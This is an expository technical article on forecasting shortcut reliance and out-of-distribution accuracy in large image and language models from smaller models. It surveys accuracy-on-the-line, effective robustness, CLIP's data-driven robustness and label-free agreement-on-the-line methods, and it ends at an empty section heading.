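# Predicting shortcut reliance in large models from families of small models

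## Shortcuts, model families and what is extrapolated

A machine-learning model can score well on data that resembles its training data by relying on a cue that stops working elsewhere. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious feature. Large models are expensive to train, so researchers try to predict this kind of failure from smaller, cheaper ones. They train or collect many small models, fit a trend to the results, and use it to estimate how a larger model should behave on a different kind of data. They predict several different quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

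The usual illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels in photographs. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives a version in which most training cows stand on grass and most training camels on sand. The animal's shape is a core feature, a cue that predicts the label both in the training photographs and in photographs from a shifted distribution. The background is the shortcut, which predicts the label only when cows are mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand. The accuracy of a standard classifier drops sharply on a test set of cows in deserts and camels in meadows.

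New photographs from the same source as the training set are in-distribution (ID) data, and photographs from a shifted source are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define these terms using the joint distribution of images X and labels Y, written P_tr(X, Y) for training and P_te(X, Y) for testing. The test data are ID if the two distributions are equal and OOD if they differ. Since distributions can differ in endless ways and no model can handle all of them, Yu and colleagues stress that researchers have to restrict the kind and degree of shift they consider.

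Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on that choice. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tested classifiers on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and found that they did poorly at camera locations absent from training, which suggests that the background is a nuisance. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) qualifies this for a related camera dataset, where the animals are often blurred, half hidden or camouflaged, and the habitat helps to narrow down the species. The shift that occurs in practice is to new cameras, and guarding too strictly against an unrealistic shift, such as Kenyan animals appearing in Guatemalan habitats, can lower accuracy on those cameras.

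Accuracy on ID test data cannot show which cue a model has learned. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to separate stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have solved the task on ID images. When the experimenters moved the objects, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position. Choosing between models by their ID accuracy has the same problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tuned classifiers for accuracy on ordinary validation data, and this selected models that relied heavily on the shortcut and did badly wherever it was unavailable.

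### Families of models and the reason to forecast

A scaling family is a set of models trained by one recipe that differ only in size, amount of data or training time. The CLIP models, which match images to captions, are an example. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind appears on two backgrounds, one on which one CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. Wang and colleagues then tested other CLIP models on the same photographs. From the smallest to the largest of five models trained on the web collection LAION-2B, average accuracy was 20.00, 15.96, 12.61, 13.49 and 10.61 percentage points lower on the hard backgrounds than on the easy ones.

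Many studies use a looser collection of public models, which makes a trend with size harder to interpret. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which gender is a misleading cue to hair colour. They scored each model on the combination of gender and hair colour it handled worst. Across the whole collection, larger models tended to score better, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The researchers then compared models that shared architecture family, training data, image resolution and patch size, and differed only in the size of the image network. In these comparisons the larger model scored 0.56 points lower on average, and it scored lower in 16 of the 26. This effect is small but opposite in direction to the pooled trend, presumably because larger public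 models tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways that help.

The practical case for forecasting is that large training runs are expensive and developers already do small ones. Estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* put the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars now, about ten times as much as in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it went to the final runs behind released models. Part of the rest went to scaling experiments. Testing pilot models for shortcuts would add little to that spending.

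A warning from the pilots is useful because a developer can still change the data. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes, so that the background carried no information about the label. A model trained on these composites was 17.3 points more accurate on similar test images than a model trained on the originals. It scored about 15% when shown only backgrounds, compared with 11% for guessing. But it did worse on unaltered photographs. Acting on a false alarm from the pilots would therefore lower accuracy somewhat, while missing a shortcut could mean repeating the full run. Developers who train agents in simulation face a similar choice about whether to change the environment.

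### Three forecasts and the range they cover

When models' accuracy on shifted data (OOD) is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data (ID), the points fall close to a straight line for many shifts, after a suitable rescaling. This pattern, known as accuracy-on-the-line, lets a forecaster predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. The plot does not include model size, so for a model that does not exist yet, the forecaster must first predict its ID accuracy and then apply the line, and errors in the two steps add up.

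A forecast of shortcut reliance from model size plots how far the model's outputs depend on the shortcut against parameters or training compute. Measuring that dependence requires an experiment that changes the shortcut and leaves the core feature alone. A developer needs this forecast to decide whether the training data should include cows on new backgrounds.

Researchers who study language models often forecast loss on one dataset from loss on another. Loss here usually means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, averaged over examples, so it depends on confidence as well as correctness. When a model gets an example wrong, its loss is about 0.9 if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.4, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01, but either case counts as one error. Two models with equal OOD accuracy can therefore have very different OOD losses.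 Average loss can also fall while errors become more frequent on the few examples where the shortcut misleads, if gains on the other examples outweigh them.

Each of these forecasts may interpolate or extrapolate. If a researcher fits a curve to models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, a prediction for a 300-million-parameter model is an interpolation, because measurements on both sides constrain it. A prediction for a 100-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation, and it holds only if the curve keeps its form for models up to 100 times larger than those measured. Accurate predictions for held-out models inside the range are weak evidence that predictions outside it will be accurate. Even interpolation can be noticeably wrong. In the LAION-2B series, averaging the neighbouring models' drops would have predicted a drop of 14.7 points for the middle model, but the measured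 drop was 12.61. For a model ten times larger than the last in the series, the five measurements are compatible with the drop either continuing to shrink or levelling off near 10 points.

Whether a prediction falls outside the range of the smaller models also depends on the axis. A very large model may have the same ID accuracy as some smaller models, in which case a prediction about it interpolates in accuracy but extrapolates in size. A trend measured under one distribution shift does not by itself show what will happen under a harsher one.

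### Why OOD accuracy is not shortcut reliance

A small calculation shows how far the two can diverge. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real model. Suppose a classifier goes by the background on a fraction r of photographs, chosen at random, and by the animal's shape on the rest, where it is right with probability c, its core accuracy. Let s be the share of photographs in which the background points to the right label. Then

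accuracy = r × s + (1 − r) × c.

The background predicts the correct label for 95% of training photographs. This falls to 85% under a mild shift, such as photographs from a neighbouring region, and to 5% under a reversed shift, where nearly all the cows are on sand. The large model in the table recognises shapes much better than the small one, and it also relies on the background more often.

| | Small model | Large model |
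|---|---|---|
| Core accuracy c | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Reliance on the shortcut r | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on ID data (s = 0.95) | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy under the mild shift (s = 0.85) | 74.5% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy under the reversed shift (s = 0.05) | 50.5% | 47.5% |

The large model gains 13 points on the mild test but loses 3 on the reversed test. A researcher with only the mild test would report that robustness improves with scale. The large model does better on any test set where the background indicates the correct class more than 20% of the time, which probably includes most collections of natural photographs. So a line fitted to mild shifts could be accurate for every model on it without showing the large model's loss on the reversed test.

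The difference between ID and OOD accuracy on the mild test does give some information about reliance. By the formula, this difference is r times the change in s, or 3 points for the small model and 5 for the large one. With a thousand photographs in each test set, the sampling error on each difference is between one and two points, so it would be hard to tell the two models apart. Under the reversed shift, the differences are 27 and 45 points.

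Real models weigh cues against each other within a single image, and a shift that changes the background usually changes other things too. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested the effect of backgrounds on CounterAnimal by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. If backgrounds had caused the whole OOD drop in accuracy, it should have vanished. For one CLIP model it shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of the drop seems to come from photographs that are harder for other reasons. An OOD drop can therefore overstate a model's reliance on a shortcut, although a good OOD score can also hide that reliance.

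### Direct measures of reliance

The most direct test reverses the cue. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) does this with pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken. Each species appears against only one background in training, and the test set includes the opposite pairings of species and background. *UNMASK* (2026) applies a comparable check to text. It takes examples that contain a suspect cue but whose label differs from the one the cue suggests, and measures how often the classifier still predicts the suggested label. It compares that rate with the rate on examples without the cue.

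The objection that Rubinstein and colleagues raised still applies to natural photographs with reversed backgrounds, but editing the images partly addresses it. Xiao and colleagues pasted the same objects onto random backgrounds from the object's own class and onto random backgrounds from any class. Both sets contain marks of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the background's class. This difference, which Xiao and colleagues call the BG-gap, ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 percentage points for classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet.

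Cue-conflict tests combine two cues that point to different labels, for instance a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin texture. The usual score is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that this ratio discards how often the model recognises either cue. A model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same 0.8 as one with 80% and 20%. This is a serious defect for work on scaling, since the score can rise from one model to the next only because texture recognition got worse.

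A deeper problem with forcing a choice is that the cue that wins a conflict need not be the one a model depends on in ordinary images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they scrambled local shape by shuffling small patches. Cue-conflict experiments had given networks of this type a reputation for relying on texture.

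Worst-group error needs no edited images, only labels for the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, divide the test data into groups by label and shortcut, compute the error in each, and take the highest:

worst-group error = max over groups g of P(prediction ≠ label | g).

The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, which combine water birds and land birds with water and land backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model's accuracy is 88.3% for water birds on water, 70.1% for water birds on land, 99.1% for land birds on land and 90.5% for land birds on water. The unweighted average of the four is 87.0%, and the worst-group error is 29.9%.

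This measure still mixes reliance with general competence. In the cow and camel calculation, accuracy where the background misleads is (1 − r) × c, so the worst-group error is 51% for the small model and 55% for the large one. A model with c = 0.98 and r = 0.5 would also have an error of 51%, but it would go by the background far more often than the small model. These two models differ in their accuracy where the background helps, which is 79% for the small model and 99% for the other. Subtracting the 49% accuracy that both have where the background misleads gives their values of r, 0.3 and 0.5.

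## Surveys that found a straight line between ID and OOD accuracy

The first evidence for accuracy-on-the-line came from a study of whether image classifiers had overfit their test sets. By 2019 researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years, so high scores might not have carried over to new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures with 10 and 1,000 classes. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original procedure for choosing and labelling them.

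Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though, and a straight line summarised the relation between old and new scores, in percent:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, because recent models would then have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in how often paid annotators had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original score to 2.1 points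 above it, and in every version the models' scores stayed close to a line.

### The probit scale

A straight line in raw accuracy cannot hold over the whole range, because accuracy stops at 0% and 100%. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, removes these limits. It is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution Φ, and it turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Recht and colleagues got a better fit with

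Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v,

where u and v are constants fitted to the models.

Three of their ImageNet models show how much the choice of scale affects a forecast. Fisher vectors, a method that predates deep networks, scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the new ones. AlexNet, an early deep network, scored 56.5% and 44.0%. The model with the best original score got 82.9% on the original images and 72.2% on the new ones. A line through the two weaker models predicts 68.5% for its new score using raw accuracies and 74.0% using probit-scaled accuracies, so the probit scale cuts the error by about half.

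Recht and colleagues also sketched how such a line could arise, without claiming that this is the true explanation. They assumed that the difficulty τ of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a model with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). The model's accuracy on the test set is then Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)). On the probit scale this is linear in s, so accuracies on any two such test sets fall on a line. The argument assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. If two models have the same ID accuracy but one relies more on the background, a single skill value cannot predict how each will do when the backgrounds change.

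### A survey of 3,000 models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. For each pair of ID and OOD data they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on the ID data, independently of one another, with different architectures, training-set sizes, random seeds and optimisation methods.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set and an OOD test set.
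3. Plot one accuracy against the other on probit axes and look for a trend.

The survey covered more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations, many of partly trained networks. On several shifts, older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as the deep networks. For some of the fits, the table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD scores that the line accounts for.

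| ID data | OOD data | R² | Models in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the test set rebuilt by Recht and colleagues | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
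| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On FMoW, the researchers also scored each model on the world region, out of five, where it did worst, generally Africa. The fit was still at least 0.98, so the pattern is not limited to average accuracy. The low figure for iWildCam is probably partly due to noise, because its score weights every species equally and many species have ten or fewer test photographs.

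A line can fit with a high R² and still have errors large enough to matter. Leaving the probit scale aside, suppose that OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across the models. An R² of 0.995 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 points. Among good models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of only 3 points, errors of that size would give an R² of about 0.78. The surveys deliberately include very weak models, which makes the fits look tighter than they would among models a developer might use.

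### Why the line invites extrapolation

The most important result for forecasting is that models stayed on the same line when one recipe changed in scale. Miller and colleagues trained ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, tested networks after each of 350 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, and trained others on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set, each change moved models along the existing line (R² = 0.99) without altering its slope or position. The same held for CINIC-10, artificial fog and the satellite images.

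A developer could therefore fit the line to small, briefly trained networks and apply it to a large one. Miller and colleagues conjectured that for several of these shifts OOD accuracy stays within one percentage point of

Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset)

for models trained in the standard way on the ID data alone. Even if this is right, with the slopes that Recht and colleagues found, overestimating the large network's ID accuracy by 2 points adds about 2.2 points to the OOD forecast on ImageNet and 3.4 on CIFAR-10.

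Later evidence on size is mostly favourable. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that applies gradually stronger changes to images, reports that larger models were more accurate on shifted images and that their higher ID accuracy explained the gain. But in one family of vision transformers, DeiT3, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 after allowing for ID accuracy. The larger DeiT3 models were still more accurate OOD, but by slightly less than their ID accuracy implied, so a forecast from the line would have been slightly too high.

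### Shifts that broke the trend

Miller and colleagues found that the linear relationship failed worst on Camelyon17, where a classifier decides whether a small patch from a microscope image of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the OOD patches from a fourth, where staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The linear fit had an R² of 0.40. Averaging each model over ten training runs gave 0.39, so random variation between runs does not explain the scatter. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet lowered the R² to 0.05.

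Randomly altering the colours of the training patches, to imitate differences between hospitals, raised average OOD accuracy and brought R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over ten runs. This suggests that the models had relied on colour to varying degrees, although the researchers did not measure this directly. The test set may also partly explain the poor fit, because its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides and so many resemble each other. In a simulation with pictures of aeroplanes and cats, the fit was far worse when the test set consisted of altered copies of one or two images per class than when it was built from hundreds.

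Artificial corruptions gave mixed results. Fog preserved the line, but adding independent random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, so that nearby pixels changed together as they do in photographs, R² was 0.93, as Miller and colleagues had expected from a simple Gaussian model of the data. It would have been hard to guess from the images that forecasts based on the line would be reliable under fog but not under independent noise.

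A flawed ID test set can also weaken the trend. An earlier version of iWildCam randomly split the photographs from the training cameras between training and ID test sets. Wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, so some ID test images were nearly identical to training images. Pretrained models clustered at high ID scores while their OOD scores varied widely. The correlation was much clearer in the later version, which splits the photographs by date.

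The trend sometimes bends, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* when they plotted results on ImageNet-A, a dataset containing only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to the chance level of 0.5%. Among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A forecaster who extrapolated the flat line from the weaker models would have predicted near-chance accuracy for every larger model and badly underestimated their performance.

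### Distance from the line

Where the line does hold, it gives a baseline for judging unusual models. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f),

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for ordinary models. OOD accuracy alone can give a misleading picture. In their example, one model drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5.

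In the survey of 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on far more data sometimes helped. On ImageNet-V2, several networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 percentage points above the line, but another network, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, was 0.23 points below it. Robustness to artificial shifts also did not reliably carry over to natural ones. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

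Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can lift the model above the line. In the tests by Recht and colleagues, a 152-layer ResNet scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet images and 67.0% on the new ones. If it guessed at random on a quarter of the images, it would score about 58.8% and 50.3%. The ImageNet line predicts about 45% OOD accuracy for a model with that ID accuracy, so the degraded model would have an effective robustness (ρ) of about 5 points despite being worse on both test sets. A positive ρ is therefore an improvement only if OOD accuracy has not fallen.

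### CLIP and the choice of training data

The largest departures from the ImageNet line came from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) tested CLIP without training it on ImageNet, by having it choose the class name that best matched each image. The gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and on natural shifts was up to 75% smaller than for ordinary ImageNet models. The CLIP models formed a separate line above the old one, so a forecaster using a line fitted to classifiers trained on ImageNet would have greatly underestimated their OOD accuracy.

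CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including its 400 million training images, its use of captions and its training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line between ID and OOD accuracy, well below that of the original CLIP.

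Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping web images and removing most of the language. On about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, a CLIP model reached 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted sets. A network that first learned from the images alone, and then from class labels found by searching the captions for class names, reached 35.7% and 18.8%, which gave it similar effective robustness to CLIP. Earlier experiments had shown that training on random subsets of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged, so they concluded that the source of the training images, rather than their number, was the main cause of effective robustness.

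This conclusion has mostly held up. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained on any of six web collections were robust to natural shifts from ImageNet, but those trained on captioned ImageNet images were not. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) notes some evidence that, with enough data and consistent, descriptive captions, models trained on captions adapt to new tasks better than image-only models. That would give language a role, but it concerns performance after further training, so it does not directly contradict the result on effective robustness.

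Part of CLIP's advantage may come from the choice of horizontal axis. ImageNet is ID data for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but not for a model trained on the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) therefore controlled for accuracy on several ID test sets, chosen to cover the training data of all the models compared, and found that CLIP's advantage diminished. The gains are also specific to certain shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally failed to improve on standard models outside the natural shifts. CLIP's training data contained almost no images like the handwritten digits in MNIST, and Radford and colleagues reported that it read only 88% of those digits correctly, which is worse than a simple classifier working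 on raw pixels.

Pretraining changes the line on some datasets but not others, and it is hard to predict which. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on each ID dataset. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these networks were further along the same line as networks without pretraining, but on iWildCam they followed a different line. The researchers conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new wildlife cameras but add little for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. So pilot models may not predict the OOD accuracy of a large model trained on data from another source, even if the pilots lie on a perfect line.

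### How far the surveys support a forecast

Accuracy on an original test set still predicts accuracy on a rebuilt one, but the relationship seems to hold for fewer kinds of shift than it appeared to in 2021. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2 for models pretrained without labels. For sketches, artistic renditions and adversarially chosen photographs, the correlation was about 0.6. Both figures come from the same models, so a narrow range of ID accuracy cannot explain the difference. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes at test time. Worst-group accuracy on ID data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy OOD, and the strength of the shift was a much better predictor.

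Most comparisons in these surveys are observational. They show how OOD accuracy varies with ID accuracy among existing models, so a developer who raises ID accuracy by some new means may not get the OOD gain that the line predicts. For example, when Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's training labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. It fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 3.8 on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. They asked whether the ImageNet gain came mainly from spurious correlations and said they could not answer confidently.

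The experiments that varied size, data and training time are less open to this objection because the researchers changed one thing at a time, but their networks were small by current standards. The surveys also usually compute R² from the same models used to fit the line, and seldom hold out the largest models to test whether a line fitted to the rest predicts their accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' survey, the most accurate CIFAR-10 models fell below the line on one rebuilt test set and above it on the other. These models had trained on extra unlabelled images, so it is unclear whether the extra data moved them off the line or the linear relationship fails at high accuracy.

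Even an accurate forecast of OOD accuracy may provide little information about shortcut reliance. In the cow and camel calculation, models that all relied on the background equally often would form a perfect line, no matter how often that was. Under the mild shift, a model that relied on it more than the others would fall only a couple of points below their line, which is easy to miss among hundreds of models.

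## Estimating the line from agreement between models, without labels

To fit a line between ID and OOD accuracy, a researcher needs the right answers for the OOD data. Unlabelled OOD data are usually much cheaper, since a hospital can supply microscope images long before a pathologist has marked the tumours. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate the line from unlabelled OOD data by counting how often pairs of models give the same answer. For models h and h′, inputs x and labels y, they define

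Acc(h) = P(h(x) = y)

Agr(h, h′) = P(h(x) = h′(x)).

The second formula does not contain the label y, so agreement can be measured on unlabeled data. Each pair of models gives one point on a plot, with ID agreement on the horizontal axis and OOD agreement on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale.

### Three properties of the agreement line

Baek and colleagues examined more than 20 shifts, using 50 networks for ImageNet-V2 and at least 150 for each of the other main shifts. They report three properties:

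1. When OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy (R² of at least 0.95), OOD agreement is also close to a linear function of ID agreement.
2. In those cases the two lines have almost the same slope and bias, where the bias is the line's intercept.
3. When the relation between ID and OOD accuracy is weak (R² of at most 0.75), the relation for agreement is weak too.

| OOD data | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Bias: accuracy, agreement | R²: accuracy, agreement |
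|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, 0.857 | −0.216, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
| FMoW | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 |

To test whether the slopes differ, the researchers compared the two slopes in 1,000 random subsets of ten models. Among the shifts with strong lines, only CIFAR-10.2 showed a significant difference. Slopes from ten models are noisy, so this test could miss small differences. It also did not cover the bias.

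The second property held only for neural networks. Agreement between pairs of random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers or other older models often followed a straight line, but with a different slope and bias from the accuracy line. A straight agreement line is therefore not enough for a forecast, because it must also match the accuracy line, and checking that requires OOD labels.

### From agreement to a forecast

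The simpler of the two methods that Baek and colleagues propose is ALine-S:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the ID data and on the unlabelled OOD data.
3. Find the slope a and bias b that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of [Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) − a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) − b]².
4. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

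For a satellite-image classifier with 80% ID accuracy on FMoW, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.842. The agreement line gives 0.954 × 0.842 − 0.121 = 0.682, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of Φ(0.682), or about 75.2%. The line fitted to labelled data gives 0.952 × 0.842 − 0.163 = 0.638, or about 73.8%. The forecast made without labels is 1.4 points higher, almost entirely because the two lines have different biases.

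ALine-D also uses the OOD agreement of the particular model in question. Write u for a model's ID accuracy on the probit scale, which is known, and z for its OOD accuracy on that scale, which is not. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, then for any pair of models

½(z + z′) = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a × [½(u + u′) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)].

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured. A set of n models gives n(n − 1)/2 such equations for n unknowns, and ALine-D solves them by least squares. Two models give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three models. With exactly three, the solution for the first model is z₁ = m₁₂ + m₁₃ − m₂₃, where mᵢⱼ is the right-hand side for models i and j.

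The right-hand side equals the pair's average ALine-S forecast plus the pair's vertical distance from the agreement line. ALine-D therefore raises its estimates for models that agree unusually often on OOD data, which helps if they agree because they are right.

A developer can use only ALine-S for a large model that does not exist yet, because ALine-D needs the model's own answers on the OOD data. To apply ALine-S, the developer uses a forecast of the model's ID accuracy.

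### Measured errors

Baek and colleagues compared their methods with four others. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD examples whose confidence is above a threshold found on ID data. DOC-Feat uses the change in average confidence between ID and OOD data. Of the other two, one uses average confidence as the estimate and the other uses the rate of agreement. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

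| OOD data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DOC-Feat | Average confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

ALine-D was the most accurate method on most shifts, although ATC did better on ImageNet-V2 (1.14 against 2.06) and average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam. Its main advantage over the confidence methods is that users can tell from scattered agreement points, such as those on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, when to distrust the forecast.

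The method also works with a single training run, but less accurately. Baek and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 every five passes through CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 after every pass through ImageNet, and treated the saved copies as separate models. The errors were 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 for independently trained networks. Using one run saves a great deal of training, but its copies have seen the same data in the same order, so they seem especially likely to share a shortcut.

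### Fine-tuned foundation models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly for a task. Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model may be so alike that they agree almost as often on OOD data as on ID data, even when they are less accurate on OOD data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make them differ: starting the final layer from random weights, shuffling the order of the training data, and training each model on a random 10% of the data.

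The agreement line reliably matched the accuracy line only when the models started from different random final layers. For classifiers built on CLIP and tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average ALine-D error was 14.6% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37.0% with shuffled data and 35.9% with random subsets. For language models answering questions about Reddit text, the errors were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%. How the models are made to differ matters less for networks trained from scratch for many passes over the data, presumably because they have more time to diverge.

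With shuffled data or random subsets, the image classifiers' agreement still closely followed a straight line, but the line was too near the diagonal. A user who checked only that the points fell on a line would have trusted the forecast and overestimated OOD accuracy.

The researchers also pooled fine-tuned language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with about 125 million to 7 billion parameters. These models fell on one accuracy line, and their agreement line matched it closely. This is encouraging for forecasts across sizes, but the researchers did not withhold the largest models and predict their results from the rest. Pooling is riskier for image models, because pretraining on different image collections can put them on different lines. The method failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

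### Adapting models to the shifted data

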